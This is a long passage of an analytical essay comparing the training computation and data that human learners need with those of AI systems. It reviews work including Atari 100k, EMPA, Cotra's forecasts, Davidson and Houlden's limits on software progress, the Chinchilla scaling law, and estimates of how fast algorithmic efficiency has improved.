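Kim's ensemble could use several thousand times more computation before it reached the child's total, but the extrapolated limit of 5.17 implies that even unlimited computation would make 200 million tokens only as useful as about 1 billion. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens and still fell well short of an adult's general competence. If the extrapolation is roughly right, using these methods with a human lifetime of computation and words would produce a system much weaker than GPT-3.

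The gains might at least carry over to larger datasets. Kim and colleagues ran experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves imply about the same multiplier at every scale. At that rate, Llama would need 3 trillion training tokens instead of 15 trillion, still about 15,000 times as many words as a person encounters by adulthood. An extrapolation across four orders of magnitude is very uncertain, but even a tenfold error wouldn't close the remaining gap.

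These limits are specific to the methods tested. A child has sight, touch and inherited brain structure as well as words, and may have a better way to learn from each experience. The experiments suggest that much of human efficiency comes from such advantages, since extra computation alone recovers so little of it. They don't show whether a method with those advantages would need more or less than 10^24 FLOP in total.

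### Games learned in two hours

Machines have done much better against people in simple video games. A test known as Atari 100k allows a program 100,000 steps in each of a set of old Atari games, which is about two hours of play. Researchers put the scores for different games on one scale:

Normalised score = (program's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

Random play scores 0, and a score of 1 matches a human games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. The program and the person therefore had similar amounts of play.

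In 2021, EfficientZero became the first program to beat this human standard on average, with a mean of about 1.9. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* recounts that EfficientZero V2 raised the mean to 2.43 in 2024. Its median was only 1.29, because very high scores on a few games raised the mean. The program still did badly at some games that offer few rewards and require long exploration.

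EfficientZero V2 learns so much from two hours of play by building an internal model of each game. Before each move, it tries several actions in the model, drops the weaker ones and looks further ahead with the rest. As it improves, it also returns to old experience and recalculates which actions it should have taken. Both procedures use computation in place of real play. A brain performs about 7 × 10^18 FLOP in two hours. One V100 processor would take 20 hours to perform that many at full speed, so a program that trains on it at that speed for longer uses more computation than a human player does during two hours of practice.

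Dreamer 4, from 2025, extends this approach to Minecraft, a large, open-world game. Its developers first trained a model of the game on 2,500 hours of recorded human play, equal to about five months of a person's waking life. The program then practised entirely inside that model. It became the first to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in the right order, without playing the real game during training. It outperformed earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. When the developers supplied the players' key presses for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, the model kept most of its ability to predict what an action would do.

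Atari games, like the ARC-AGI-3 games, have fixed rules and clear goals, which much human work lacks. A program that beats people after two hours of play therefore shows that human sample efficiency is attainable on a narrow task, but it is weak evidence of how much computation general competence needs.

### Removing and supplying priors

Two hours of play is also different for a person, who already knows that ladders are for climbing and spikes are dangerous. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues measured the effect of such prior knowledge by changing the appearance of a simple platform game. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, some versions replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks or used patterned backgrounds to hide which surfaces a player could stand on. Others made things that worked alike look different, or rotated the whole game by 90 degrees so that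 gravity seemed to pull sideways.

The underlying game stayed the same, but several of these changes slowed people substantially. Hiding the main visual cues about objects all at once raised the average time to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves. The priors had therefore saved them at least 90% of the time and a similar share of the computation their brains would have done.

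The researchers also trained a curiosity-driven program on a smaller game of the same kind, rewarding it for reaching situations it couldn't yet predict. Hiding what objects were or which surfaces were usable made little difference, since the program had never relied on such knowledge. But it slowed down when similar things no longer looked alike.

This experiment can't separate inherited priors from learned ones. Nobody is born knowing that keys open doors, but the expectation that things fall may be partly innate. The tenfold difference also measures only part of the benefit of people's priors, because even in the hardest version they could still see shapes, remember where they had been and expect objects to go on existing.

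Tsividis and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did the reverse by giving a program priors. They built the program, EMPA, around concepts that infants seem to have: objects, physics, agents that act on their own, and goals. EMPA starts a new game with many possible theories about how the game's objects behave, such as which ones move by themselves and what happens when two touch. It acts to test these theories, raises the probability of those that fit what it observes, and uses the most likely ones to plan a way to win.

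On a collection of Atari-style games, many of which require planning and exploration, EMPA learned from nearly as little play as people did. A reader discussing the LessWrong essay cited this as further evidence that priors explain human sample efficiency. Someone replied that EMPA isn't a deep learning system, so it provides no evidence about what deep learning can do. This objection matters for the essay's claim, but not for the argument from human learning, which requires only that some efficient procedure exists.

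EMPA is also the clearest example here of a short specification replacing a great deal of experience. People wrote its concepts into the program by hand, so it didn't need computation to discover that the world contains objects. The same concepts would help little with learning French or tax law. For those, a developer would need either a much broader set of concepts, which nobody knows how to write, or a general way for the program to learn them.

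Some useful priors may be easier to supply. The essay cites curiosity rewards, which helped Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a larger Atari collection, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, where players must explore for a long time before scoring. A reward for novelty takes little code and works in many games. But Agent57 still needed far more than two hours of play per game, so curiosity rewards did not bring its learning speed close to a person's.

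## Calculations of how far training compute could fall

Nobody has trained a machine to adult competence on a human-sized compute budget, so estimates of how far training compute could fall come from calculation. In Cotra's calculation, it stops falling well above the human figure of 10^24 FLOP. A later calculation by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden goes far beyond the efficiency of human learning, to software that gets ten thousand to ten billion times as much from the same computation.

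### Cotra's caps on algorithmic progress

Cotra expected better methods to reduce the training requirement under each of her six hypotheses. For each, she chose a halving time (the number of years progress would take to halve the requirement) and a maximum reduction by 2100.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement in 2020 | Halving time | Maximum reduction | Requirement by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
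| Lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 3.5 years | 100 times | 10^26 FLOP |
| Short-horizon network | 10^31 FLOP | 3 years | 100 times | 3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 3 years | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 2 years | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^31 FLOP |
| Long-horizon network | 10^38 FLOP | 2 years | 10,000 times | 10^34 FLOP |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 2 years | 100,000 times | 10^36 FLOP |

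The horizon is the length of experience a network needs before it gets feedback. The genome hypothesis bases the number of parameters on the size of the human genome. All the figures are rough, so the rows don't divide exactly.

If these halving times held steady, the reductions would reach their caps between about 2040 and 2053. For the rest of the century, only the caps would keep the requirement from falling further. Cotra allowed larger reductions where the starting requirement was higher, but her final figures still span ten orders of magnitude.

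Human learning doesn't justify any of these caps. The lowest floor in the last column, 10^26 FLOP, is a hundred times the central estimate for a human lifetime, and human learning can't show that learning requires more compute than humans use. That floor fits the human case only if the brain's computation is at the top of Carlsmith's range, or if a newborn's inherited specification reduces the compute needed for learning a hundredfold in a way developers can never reproduce. The other five floors are even harder to reconcile with human learning. If research could reach human efficiency, all six requirements would eventually fall to 10^24 FLOP or less, and the choice between the hypotheses would affect only how long that took.

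The caps make more sense as forecasts of what researchers would achieve in eighty years. Cotra distinguished incremental progress from breakthroughs that make an impossibly expensive training run feasible, and all the evidence she cited for her halving times was of incremental progress. A cap of 100 or 1,000 times is a reasonable guess about how much refinements to the methods of 2020 would reduce training compute, but a method as good as the brain's would probably be a breakthrough.

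### The distance from an automated researcher to a human learner

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates AI progress after AI systems take over AI research. In the simulation, progress slows as software approaches its effective limit, the point at which no further improvement could get more capability from the same computation. Davidson and Houlden therefore needed an estimate of how much software could still improve.

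They start from the first system that can fully automate AI research. By their definition, it can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They assume that training it takes 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI expected the largest developer to be able to use by the end of the decade. The gap to human learning is then:

10^28 FLOP ÷ 10^24 FLOP = 10^4

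The comparison is fair only if the two training processes produce equally good researchers, so Davidson and Houlden also assume that the trained system does as much useful research per FLOP as a human expert's brain. A company with 10^21 FLOP/s could then run a million systems at the brain's rate of 10^15 FLOP/s. If it employs 1,000 researchers, that is 1,000 human-equivalents per researcher, close to the 30 copies at 30 times human speed in Davidson and Houlden's definition.

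They call this a "very toy calculation" and widen their estimate of the gap to between two and six orders of magnitude to allow for uncertainty about both the brain and the AI system. Carlsmith's range for the brain alone would account for all of that spread. If the AI system's training compute is also uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, the range should be wider.

A companion piece, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), gives a gap of five orders of magnitude because it starts from a training run of 10^29 FLOP, its guess for a model as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-2. The human benchmark is the same, so the extra order of magnitude comes entirely from assuming a system that takes more compute to train. On Patel's figures, leading models took between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP. If one of those were good enough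 to automate research, the gap would be only 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude.

### Seven ways to improve on human learning

Davidson and Houlden then ask how much an AI system's training could improve on human learning. They list seven sources of improvement, three in the data and four in the learner.

| Source of improvement | Reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| More data | The brain has far more synapses than experiences to train them with | 10 to 100,000 times |
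| More relevant data | An expert spends at most 8 hours a day on focused learning in her field | At least 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | Excellent teachers, and later AI systems, could prepare better material | At least 3, plausibly 300 times |
| Fewer physical constraints | Brain signals travel slowly and synapses adjust only to nearby activity | 3 to 100 times |
| Variation between people | Combining the best human genes might add 100 IQ points | 3 to 10 times |
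| A better learning algorithm | Evolution searches blindly and a genome can hold only a short program | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination | AI systems could share their internal states, while people have to use language | 3 to 10 times |

Some of these gains come from things computers can do and brains can't. A computer can use one set of parameters in many parts of a network, so a pattern learned in one corner of a picture helps in every other corner. It can also work out how each parameter affects the final error and adjust them all at once, whereas a synapse responds only to what happens around it. But Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that chips have constraints of their own, such as slow access to memory, and that evolution had the advantage of developing the brain's hardware and software together.

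The figure for human variation is a rough conversion, based on a guess that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning would be worth about 30 IQ points. At that rate, a gain of 100 points corresponds to 3.3 doublings, or about ten times the computation.

Multiplying the lowest estimates, and then the highest, gives:

10 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 ≈ 7 × 10^3

100,000 × 10 × 300 × 100 × 10 × 30 × 10 ≈ 9 × 10^13

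The total is therefore about 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden found the high end "extremely high" and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10 orders. Adding the gap of 2 to 6 orders between the first automated researcher and a person gives 6 to 16 orders.

An earlier version put the high end at 12 orders of magnitude. A reader added up the factors and got 14, and doubted that even this was too high for a limit on what arbitrarily advanced technology could do, noting that the cost of a transistor fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson and Houlden corrected the sum but kept the limit of 10. The transistor is a weak precedent because the first ones were far worse than anything in nature, while these seven gains start from a brain that evolution had already refined.

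The high total also requires every factor to take its highest value at once. If the factors are instead independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, measured in orders of magnitude, the total has a 90% chance of lying between about 6.6 and 11.2 orders. A limit of 10 orders is slightly cautious on those assumptions, but the assumptions are generous because at least some of the factors overlap.

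The clearest overlap is between more data and better data, because a learner with well-chosen material needs less of it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Bi and colleagues which found that higher-quality text lowered the best amount of training data for a language model of a given size. A machine therefore can't get the full gain both from using extra data to learn 100,000 times more efficiently and from needing less data.

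Training only on data from the relevant field might save computation but produce a slower learner. The platform-game experiments showed how much people rely on general knowledge when they learn something new, so an AI researcher's years of play, poetry and history may help her learn her job even though they look irrelevant to it.

### More capability or less computation

Davidson and Houlden's 4 to 10 orders of magnitude refer to how much more capable a system could become with the same training compute. They add in a footnote that the possible reduction in compute for the same capability "could be much smaller", because it has hard limits. For example, they point out that nobody could train a human-level system with the computation GPT-4 uses for a single pass through its network.

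The difference is easy to see by treating the upper figure as a reduction:

10^24 FLOP ÷ 10^10 = 10^14 FLOP

The brain does 10^14 FLOP of computation in a tenth of a second. GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP to predict one token, so 10^14 FLOP would be enough for it to process fewer than 300 tokens, without any training on them. Spread over the 200 million words that a person hears and reads by adulthood, 10^14 FLOP would be 500,000 FLOP per word. Even the lower figure, a reduction of four orders of magnitude, would leave only 10^20 FLOP for a person's whole education, or about 28 hours of brain computation.

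Several of the seven gains make little sense as reductions in training compute. Better coordination lets a team of trained systems accomplish more, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to train each one to the level of an ordinary adult. More relevant data reduces compute by a factor of about three if a system studies its subject for 24 hours a day while a person studies for eight. But the system would then know only one profession, which is a narrower target than adult competence.

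Davidson and Houlden suggest that the limit of improving the learning algorithm could be for AI systems to write knowledge directly into a program instead of having it learn. The finished program would need no training compute, but producing it would still take computation. A minimum for training compute is therefore meaningful only if the starting point is fixed, just as the human figure assumes a newborn's brain.

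The argument from human learning is usually about reductions in training compute, so the further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude can't simply be subtracted from 10^24 FLOP. Davidson and Houlden were uneasy about how far their estimate exceeds the historical record, in which the largest well-supported gain was a hundredfold, for models as good as GPT-2. That record measures reductions at a fixed capability, so it is weak evidence against large gains in the other direction but better evidence against enormous reductions.

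### The "undertrained" brain

More data is the largest of the seven factors, and it accounts for up to five of the 14 orders. It comes from the best-known scaling law for language models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find out how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between a larger network and more text. They fitted this formula to the results:

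L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because even a perfect predictor can't know which word a writer will choose. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data.

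Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks, and developers have since used the "Chinchilla law" as a guide.

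Davidson and Houlden apply the law to a person. They count about 10^14 synapses as parameters, and one data point per second for 30 years, or about 10^9 in all. That is one data point for every 100,000 parameters, which is two million times below the recommended ratio. The formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.007 + 1.240 ≈ 2.94

Nearly all of the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of data, and the vast number of synapses contributes almost nothing. A much smaller network with more data can therefore reach the same loss. The cheapest one is the size at which 1% more parameters and 1% more data would help equally, which works out at about 2.5 × 10^8 parameters and 8.4 × 10^9 tokens:

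L = 1.69 + 0.567 + 0.684 ≈ 2.94

The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives the computation for each:

Brain: 6 × 10^14 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

Small model: 6 × 2.5 × 10^8 × 8.4 × 10^9 ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP

The small model takes about 47,000 times less compute to train, or 4.7 orders of magnitude. The arithmetic is sound, and the result barely depends on the formula's exact constants, although the published ones were flawed. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original results from the colours of points in a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original researchers had rounded the constants too much, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The published formula recommends about 70 tokens per parameter for a model on Chinchilla's scale, whereas the refitted one agrees with the 20 used to train Chinchilla.

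| Constants | Parameters of matching model | Training tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.5 × 10^8 | 8.4 × 10^9 | 4.7 orders |
| As published, before rounding | 3.5 × 10^8 | 8.3 × 10^9 | 4.5 orders |
| Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.9 × 10^8 | 7.0 × 10^9 | 4.7 orders |

The middle row matches the 4.5 orders that Davidson and Houlden report, from code that Besiroglu wrote for them.

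A language model with 250 million parameters, trained on 8 billion tokens, falls far short of an adult's abilities. The largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, had six times as many parameters, and GPT-3 took more than 20,000 times as much computation to train and still fell well short of a person's general competence. If the formula described people, a single graphics processor could have trained a machine with human abilities years ago, since one V100 could perform the 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP in about a day and a half.

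One explanation is that the formula doesn't hold for brains, which get far more from each experience than a language model gets from a token. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The brain has thousands of times more synapses (10^14) than the largest of these models had parameters, and fewer data points (10^9) than any of them had tokens. Even among language models, the formula fails when data is very scarce. Besiroglu and colleagues had to exclude five models trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. The brain's ratio of data points to synapses is 40,000 times lower still. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the formula predicts poorly beyond the runs used to fit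 it, and gets worse the further it extrapolates in compute. The advice to increase parameters and data together is better supported. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the key results hold under three ways of counting a model's parameters.

Loss may also be the wrong measure of human ability. By the formula, GPT-3 has a loss of about 2.0, so it typically gives the correct next token a probability of around 14%. A loss of 2.94 corresponds to about 5%. People may be that poor at guessing the next token. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that even GPT-2 seemed better than people at this task, while remaining far behind them at almost everything else. The essay suggests that people predict the important words better. On that view, even if the small model matched a person's loss, it wouldn't have the person's competence, which is what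 matters for the saving.

The result also depends on counting one data point per second. Patel's upper estimate of what a person takes in through the senses is hundreds of billions of tokens. With 10^11 data points instead of 10^9, the formula matches the brain with a model of about 10^10 parameters, trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is only 20 times less than a lifetime estimate of 10^24 FLOP.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain's architecture "might have a completely different optimal scaling to Chinchilla", and their range for this factor starts as low as ten. Their underlying point, that animals don't live long enough to train a large brain fully, is reasonable. The matching learner would be a creature with a 400,000th of a person's synapses that kept learning for about 270 years, a design evolution could hardly have tried.

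But a large brain with little experience may suit an animal's needs. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for reaching the lowest loss with a fixed training budget. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run train it on far more tokens per parameter. An animal has to become competent quickly to survive, so years of experience are scarcer than computation. A machine doesn't have that constraint, and it could well gain something from a smaller network and longer training. The size of the gain depends on the scaling law for the brain's learning method, which nobody has measured.

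Without the factor for more data, the other six multiply to about 3 to 9 orders of magnitude. This range still measures gains in capability, and Davidson and Houlden describe the whole exercise as largely guesswork.

### Whether more parameters explain human sample efficiency

The same formula can test whether people learn from so little data because their brains are so large. By Patel's figures, the brain has about 20 times as many synapses as a leading model has parameters, so a model 20 times larger might learn from as little data as a person does.

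In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel rejects this with a thought experiment. Start with a model that divides its compute between size and data in the best proportion, then give it infinitely many parameters. The second term of the formula disappears, so the third can grow until the total loss is back where it began. At the best proportion, the size term is 0.28 ÷ 0.34, or 0.82 times, as large as the data term. The data term can therefore become 1.82 times as large:

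Reduction in data = 1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28) ≈ 8.5 times

The reduction in data is the same whatever the model's original size. With the refitted constants, it is a factor of about 7, which Patel rounds up to 10. A model that needed 10 trillion tokens would still need more than a trillion, about 6,000 times as many as a person's 200 million words. Enlarging the model only to the brain's size, from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters, would cut the data needed by a factor of about 4.5. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

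That conclusion is hard to avoid for networks trained in the usual way. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, accepts it and proposes a different way to train them. It proposes training a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly over 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words of very varied and carefully filtered text, the same amount as in the BabyLM competition's largest track.

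A network so much larger than its dataset would normally memorise it. Gwern proposes to prevent this by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Large steps would move the network away from solutions that depend on memorised details, and small steps would let it settle into a more general one. The idea comes from grokking, an effect seen in small experiments with arithmetic. In these experiments, a network first memorises the examples and fails on new ones. After much more training, it sometimes begins to solve the new ones too, because it has found a general method.

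Gwern bases the proposed size partly on theoretical work on why tiny changes to a picture can fool an image classifier. That work suggests networks may need at least a hundred times more parameters than usual to learn smooth boundaries between categories. A comparable increase would give a model like GPT-3 tens or hundreds of trillions of parameters.

The proposal also fits the human budget surprisingly well. With 100 trillion parameters and about 130 million tokens:

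6 × 10^14 × 1.3 × 10^8 ≈ 8 × 10^22 FLOP per pass

About a dozen passes would use 10^24 FLOP. If this worked, it would match people in both data and computation, which no existing method comes close to doing. Nobody has tried it, and Gwern says there is essentially no research on training language models with more than 10 trillion parameters. The largest single networks in Kim and colleagues' data-efficiency experiments were about 70,000 times smaller than the proposed one. Gwern suggests starting with hard arithmetic problems on small models, to see whether the unusual training changes the scaling law's exponents or only its constants. Changing the exponents would matter far more, because the benefits would keep growing with scale.

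LessWrong readers raised several objections in 2026. One argued that good generalisation doesn't require huge networks, because well-chosen regularisation lets an ordinary network learn general solutions smoothly, without memorising first. Another replied that this shows only that grokking is unnecessary, and doesn't answer the separate argument for large networks. That reply fits Kim and colleagues' finding that larger models kept improving once weight decay was strong enough.

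Another reader repeated Patel's calculation that infinite model size would improve data efficiency by about one order of magnitude, while the gap between people and machines is three to six. Gwern agreed that the proposal would need a much better scaling curve than Chinchilla's, but denied that Chinchilla's curve rules one out. The Chinchilla experiments were designed to find the best use of compute for one type of network trained on ordinary text, so nobody had tuned those models to learn as much as possible from each sentence. Methods such as ensembles and heavier weight decay have since improved data efficiency by up to about ten times. Gwern compared Patel's argument to concluding that today's models can't exist because an older kind of network scaled poorly.

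He is right that the formula can't rule out a method it never covered. But the tenfold gains are about as large as the gain Patel allows for infinite size, so they don't yet show a new curve. Kim and colleagues extrapolated a gain of only about fivefold for unlimited compute.

The essay also contains evidence against its own explanation that size makes a learner quick. If it did, the largest brains should develop fastest, yet people, elephants and whales have some of the longest childhoods of any animals. Brain size also explains surprisingly little about the differences between people. A reader instead attributed most of human sample efficiency to inherited priors compact enough to fit in a genome. That would fit the experiment in which training on simple grid patterns made a language model learn faster, and it would mean that a giant network without those priors would still learn slowly.

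### How close the brain is to its limits

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who writes on LessWrong, argues that there isn't much room to improve on the brain's efficiency, because it is already near the practical physical limits. If he is right, progress would slow soon after a machine matched the brain, because most of the possible gains would already have been made.

Cannell's argument is mainly about energy. Moving information takes energy in proportion to the distance, and the brain avoids most of this energy use by storing memory where it computes. He puts the brain's advantage over a conventional chip at roughly 10,000 times. Graphics processors make up much of the difference by fetching a value once and applying it to many copies of a network at the same time.

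Cannell accepts that machines could learn as efficiently as people and disputes only how far they could surpass that efficiency. He thinks they can't match it yet because researchers don't know the algorithm. If they did, he estimates, about 1,000 graphics processors could train 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network together and give them a human lifetime's worth of learning in about a month. A thousand processors at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, so his estimate agrees with the lifetime figure.

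Other readers questioned the physics. By Forethought's estimate, Landauer's principle allows about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, almost six orders of magnitude less. Cannell replies in effect that real machines can't approach the limit because they must also send signals reliably along wires. One critic countered that Ethernet equipment sends ten billion bits a second through 100 metres of copper cable with a few watts at each end, which is less energy than Cannell's model of wires seems to require.

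Even if Cannell is right about energy, his conclusion doesn't carry over to training compute. Energy efficiency is measured by the joules each operation takes, while the lifetime estimate counts operations. A reader asked whether the same argument would make every animal's brain near-optimal. If so, a mouse's brain is as close to the physical limits as a person's, and something other than energy efficiency must explain the large difference in what they can learn. We could then infer little from the hardware's efficiency about how many operations a good learning method needs.

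Cannell's better argument is that brains and artificial networks developed in very different ways, yet need comparable amounts of computation for tasks such as recognising objects. He takes this as real evidence that no far more efficient method exists. A critic considered it weak evidence, since a third kind of algorithm might beat both. Brains are slow, so evolution could use only methods that finish in a few steps, with many neurons working at once. The critic compared this to calculating a sine in two clock cycles, which requires looking it up in an enormous table, whereas a programmer with 200 cycles needs no table. Cannell answered that long sequences of steps waste energy when each step has to fetch data from a distant memory. This is again a point about energy, and such a program might still need far fewer operations.

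Some evidence suggests that human learning needs less compute than a whole brain uses. According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, children who lose a large part of the brain early, even a whole hemisphere, can still develop remarkably well. The essay also cites ravens and parrots, which have small brains but behave in ways almost as complex as chimpanzees do. If a child with half a brain can reach ordinary competence in the usual number of years, then roughly half of the 10^24 FLOP is unnecessary for reaching it. There is no comparable biological evidence of a person reaching competence with a thousandth of that total.

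Evolution also did not select for the greatest possible efficiency. Another of Cannell's critics suggested that humans are simply the first species clever enough to build a technological civilisation, and that the first such species will probably exceed the required intelligence only slightly. Cannell agreed that, on this view, the human case is little evidence about the limits of biology. It therefore doesn't support a floor at 10^24 FLOP or show how far below that figure a better design could go.

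## How fast training has become more efficient

By most estimates, the training compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen several-fold each year. The estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold, mainly because researchers have measured different things. Some of the gains come from machines that learn better, but others come from better training text or copying stronger models.

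The method is simple in outline. Researchers fix a level of performance, find the least training compute that reached it in successive years, and fit a rate to the results. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the boom in neural networks. When AlexNet could name five possible labels for a photograph, the right one was among them 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks from scratch until they matched that accuracy, then counted the computation:

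Training FLOP = FLOP per image × images per pass × number of passes

EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. A factor of 44 is about 5.5 halvings, and seven years is 84 months:

84 months ÷ 5.5 ≈ 15 months per halving

44^(1 ÷ 7) ≈ 1.7 times per year

Hernandez and Brown's published figure is that the compute needed to train a network to the same performance halved every 16 months. They fitted a curve to all six networks that held the efficiency record at some point. They also split each gain into two parts, shown here for five of the six networks.

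| Network | Reduction in passes through the images | Reduction in computation per pass | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogleNet | 11 times | 0.38 times | 4.3 times |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 times | 1.35 times | 11 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 times | 5.5 times | 25 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 times | 2 times | 44 times |

GoogleNet did more than twice as much computation per pass through the training data as AlexNet, but it learned so much faster that it needed less computation overall. EfficientNet needed about four passes, compared with AlexNet's 90.

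Even with a clear target, the measured gain depends on the researchers' choices. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 passes and took another 28 to gain the last 0.3 percentage points. If its developers had stopped there at 62, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the learning rate fell during training, which often made the later networks look two to four times more efficient.

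They found a similar rate at a higher level of accuracy on the same images, and faster rates for translation and for the games Go and Dota. In translation, a 2017 network matched one from 2014 with 61 times less computation, or about four times less each year. For computer vision more broadly, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* cites a later estimate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5 times.

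### Estimates for language models

Retraining every important language model would cost far too much, so researchers usually infer the rate from published results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They knew each model's size, the amount of its training text and how well it predicted passages from Wikipedia or a standard collection called the Penn Treebank. They adapted Hoffmann's scaling law so that each parameter and each token counts for more as the years pass:

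L = A ÷ (N·e^(nt))^α + B ÷ (D·e^(dt))^β

L, N and D again stand for error, parameters and training tokens, and t is time in years. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, better methods increase effective compute at the combined rate n + d.

On this model, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). Combining the ten best versions of the formula gave a slightly shorter halving time of 7.8 months, and people usually round the result to a factor of three a year. A later recalculation with updated data kept that central figure but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64.

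Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the rate implies a 22,000-fold gain, but Ho and colleagues warned that they had not observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Developers' computing budgets also grew about a millionfold over the same years, which makes it hard to separate the effects of better methods and more computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Ho himself, acknowledges that the formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as low as a ninth of the estimate.

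Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced prediction error with a broader measure of capability. They combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into one scale, on which each model has a capability and each test a difficulty. When the two are equal, the model should score about 50%. They then related capability to training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

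C is the model's capability and F its training compute. The constant k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year:

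e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times less compute each year

Small differences in k greatly change the estimated yearly gain because the calculation divides by k inside an exponential. The estimate is 4 times a year based on the Llama 2 models and 20 times a year based on the Llama 3.1 models, with a full range of 1 to 50. Only twelve models were used to determine k. When Ho and colleagues tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9 times a year.

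### Reaching a capability and catching up with it

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reports much faster progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He defines catch-up progress as the fall in the compute needed to train a model with a given capability after some developer has first reached it. Frontier progress is the improvement in methods that lets leading developers reach new capabilities with the compute they have. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating a counterfactual, such as how much compute 2012 methods would have needed to produce a 2023 model, because nobody trained such a model with those methods.

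Catch-up is easier to measure and probably faster. Once a strong model exists, other developers know the capability is attainable, and they may learn how the leader achieved it. They can also use the strong model to write training text for a smaller one, or distil it directly.

Scher scored models released between 2023 and 2025 on an index that averages ten tests. For each level of the index, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute required fell by a factor of 16 a year (1.21 orders of magnitude). An average weighted toward the levels he trusted most gave a factor of nearly 60 (1.76 orders of magnitude). After considering other evidence, he estimated a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

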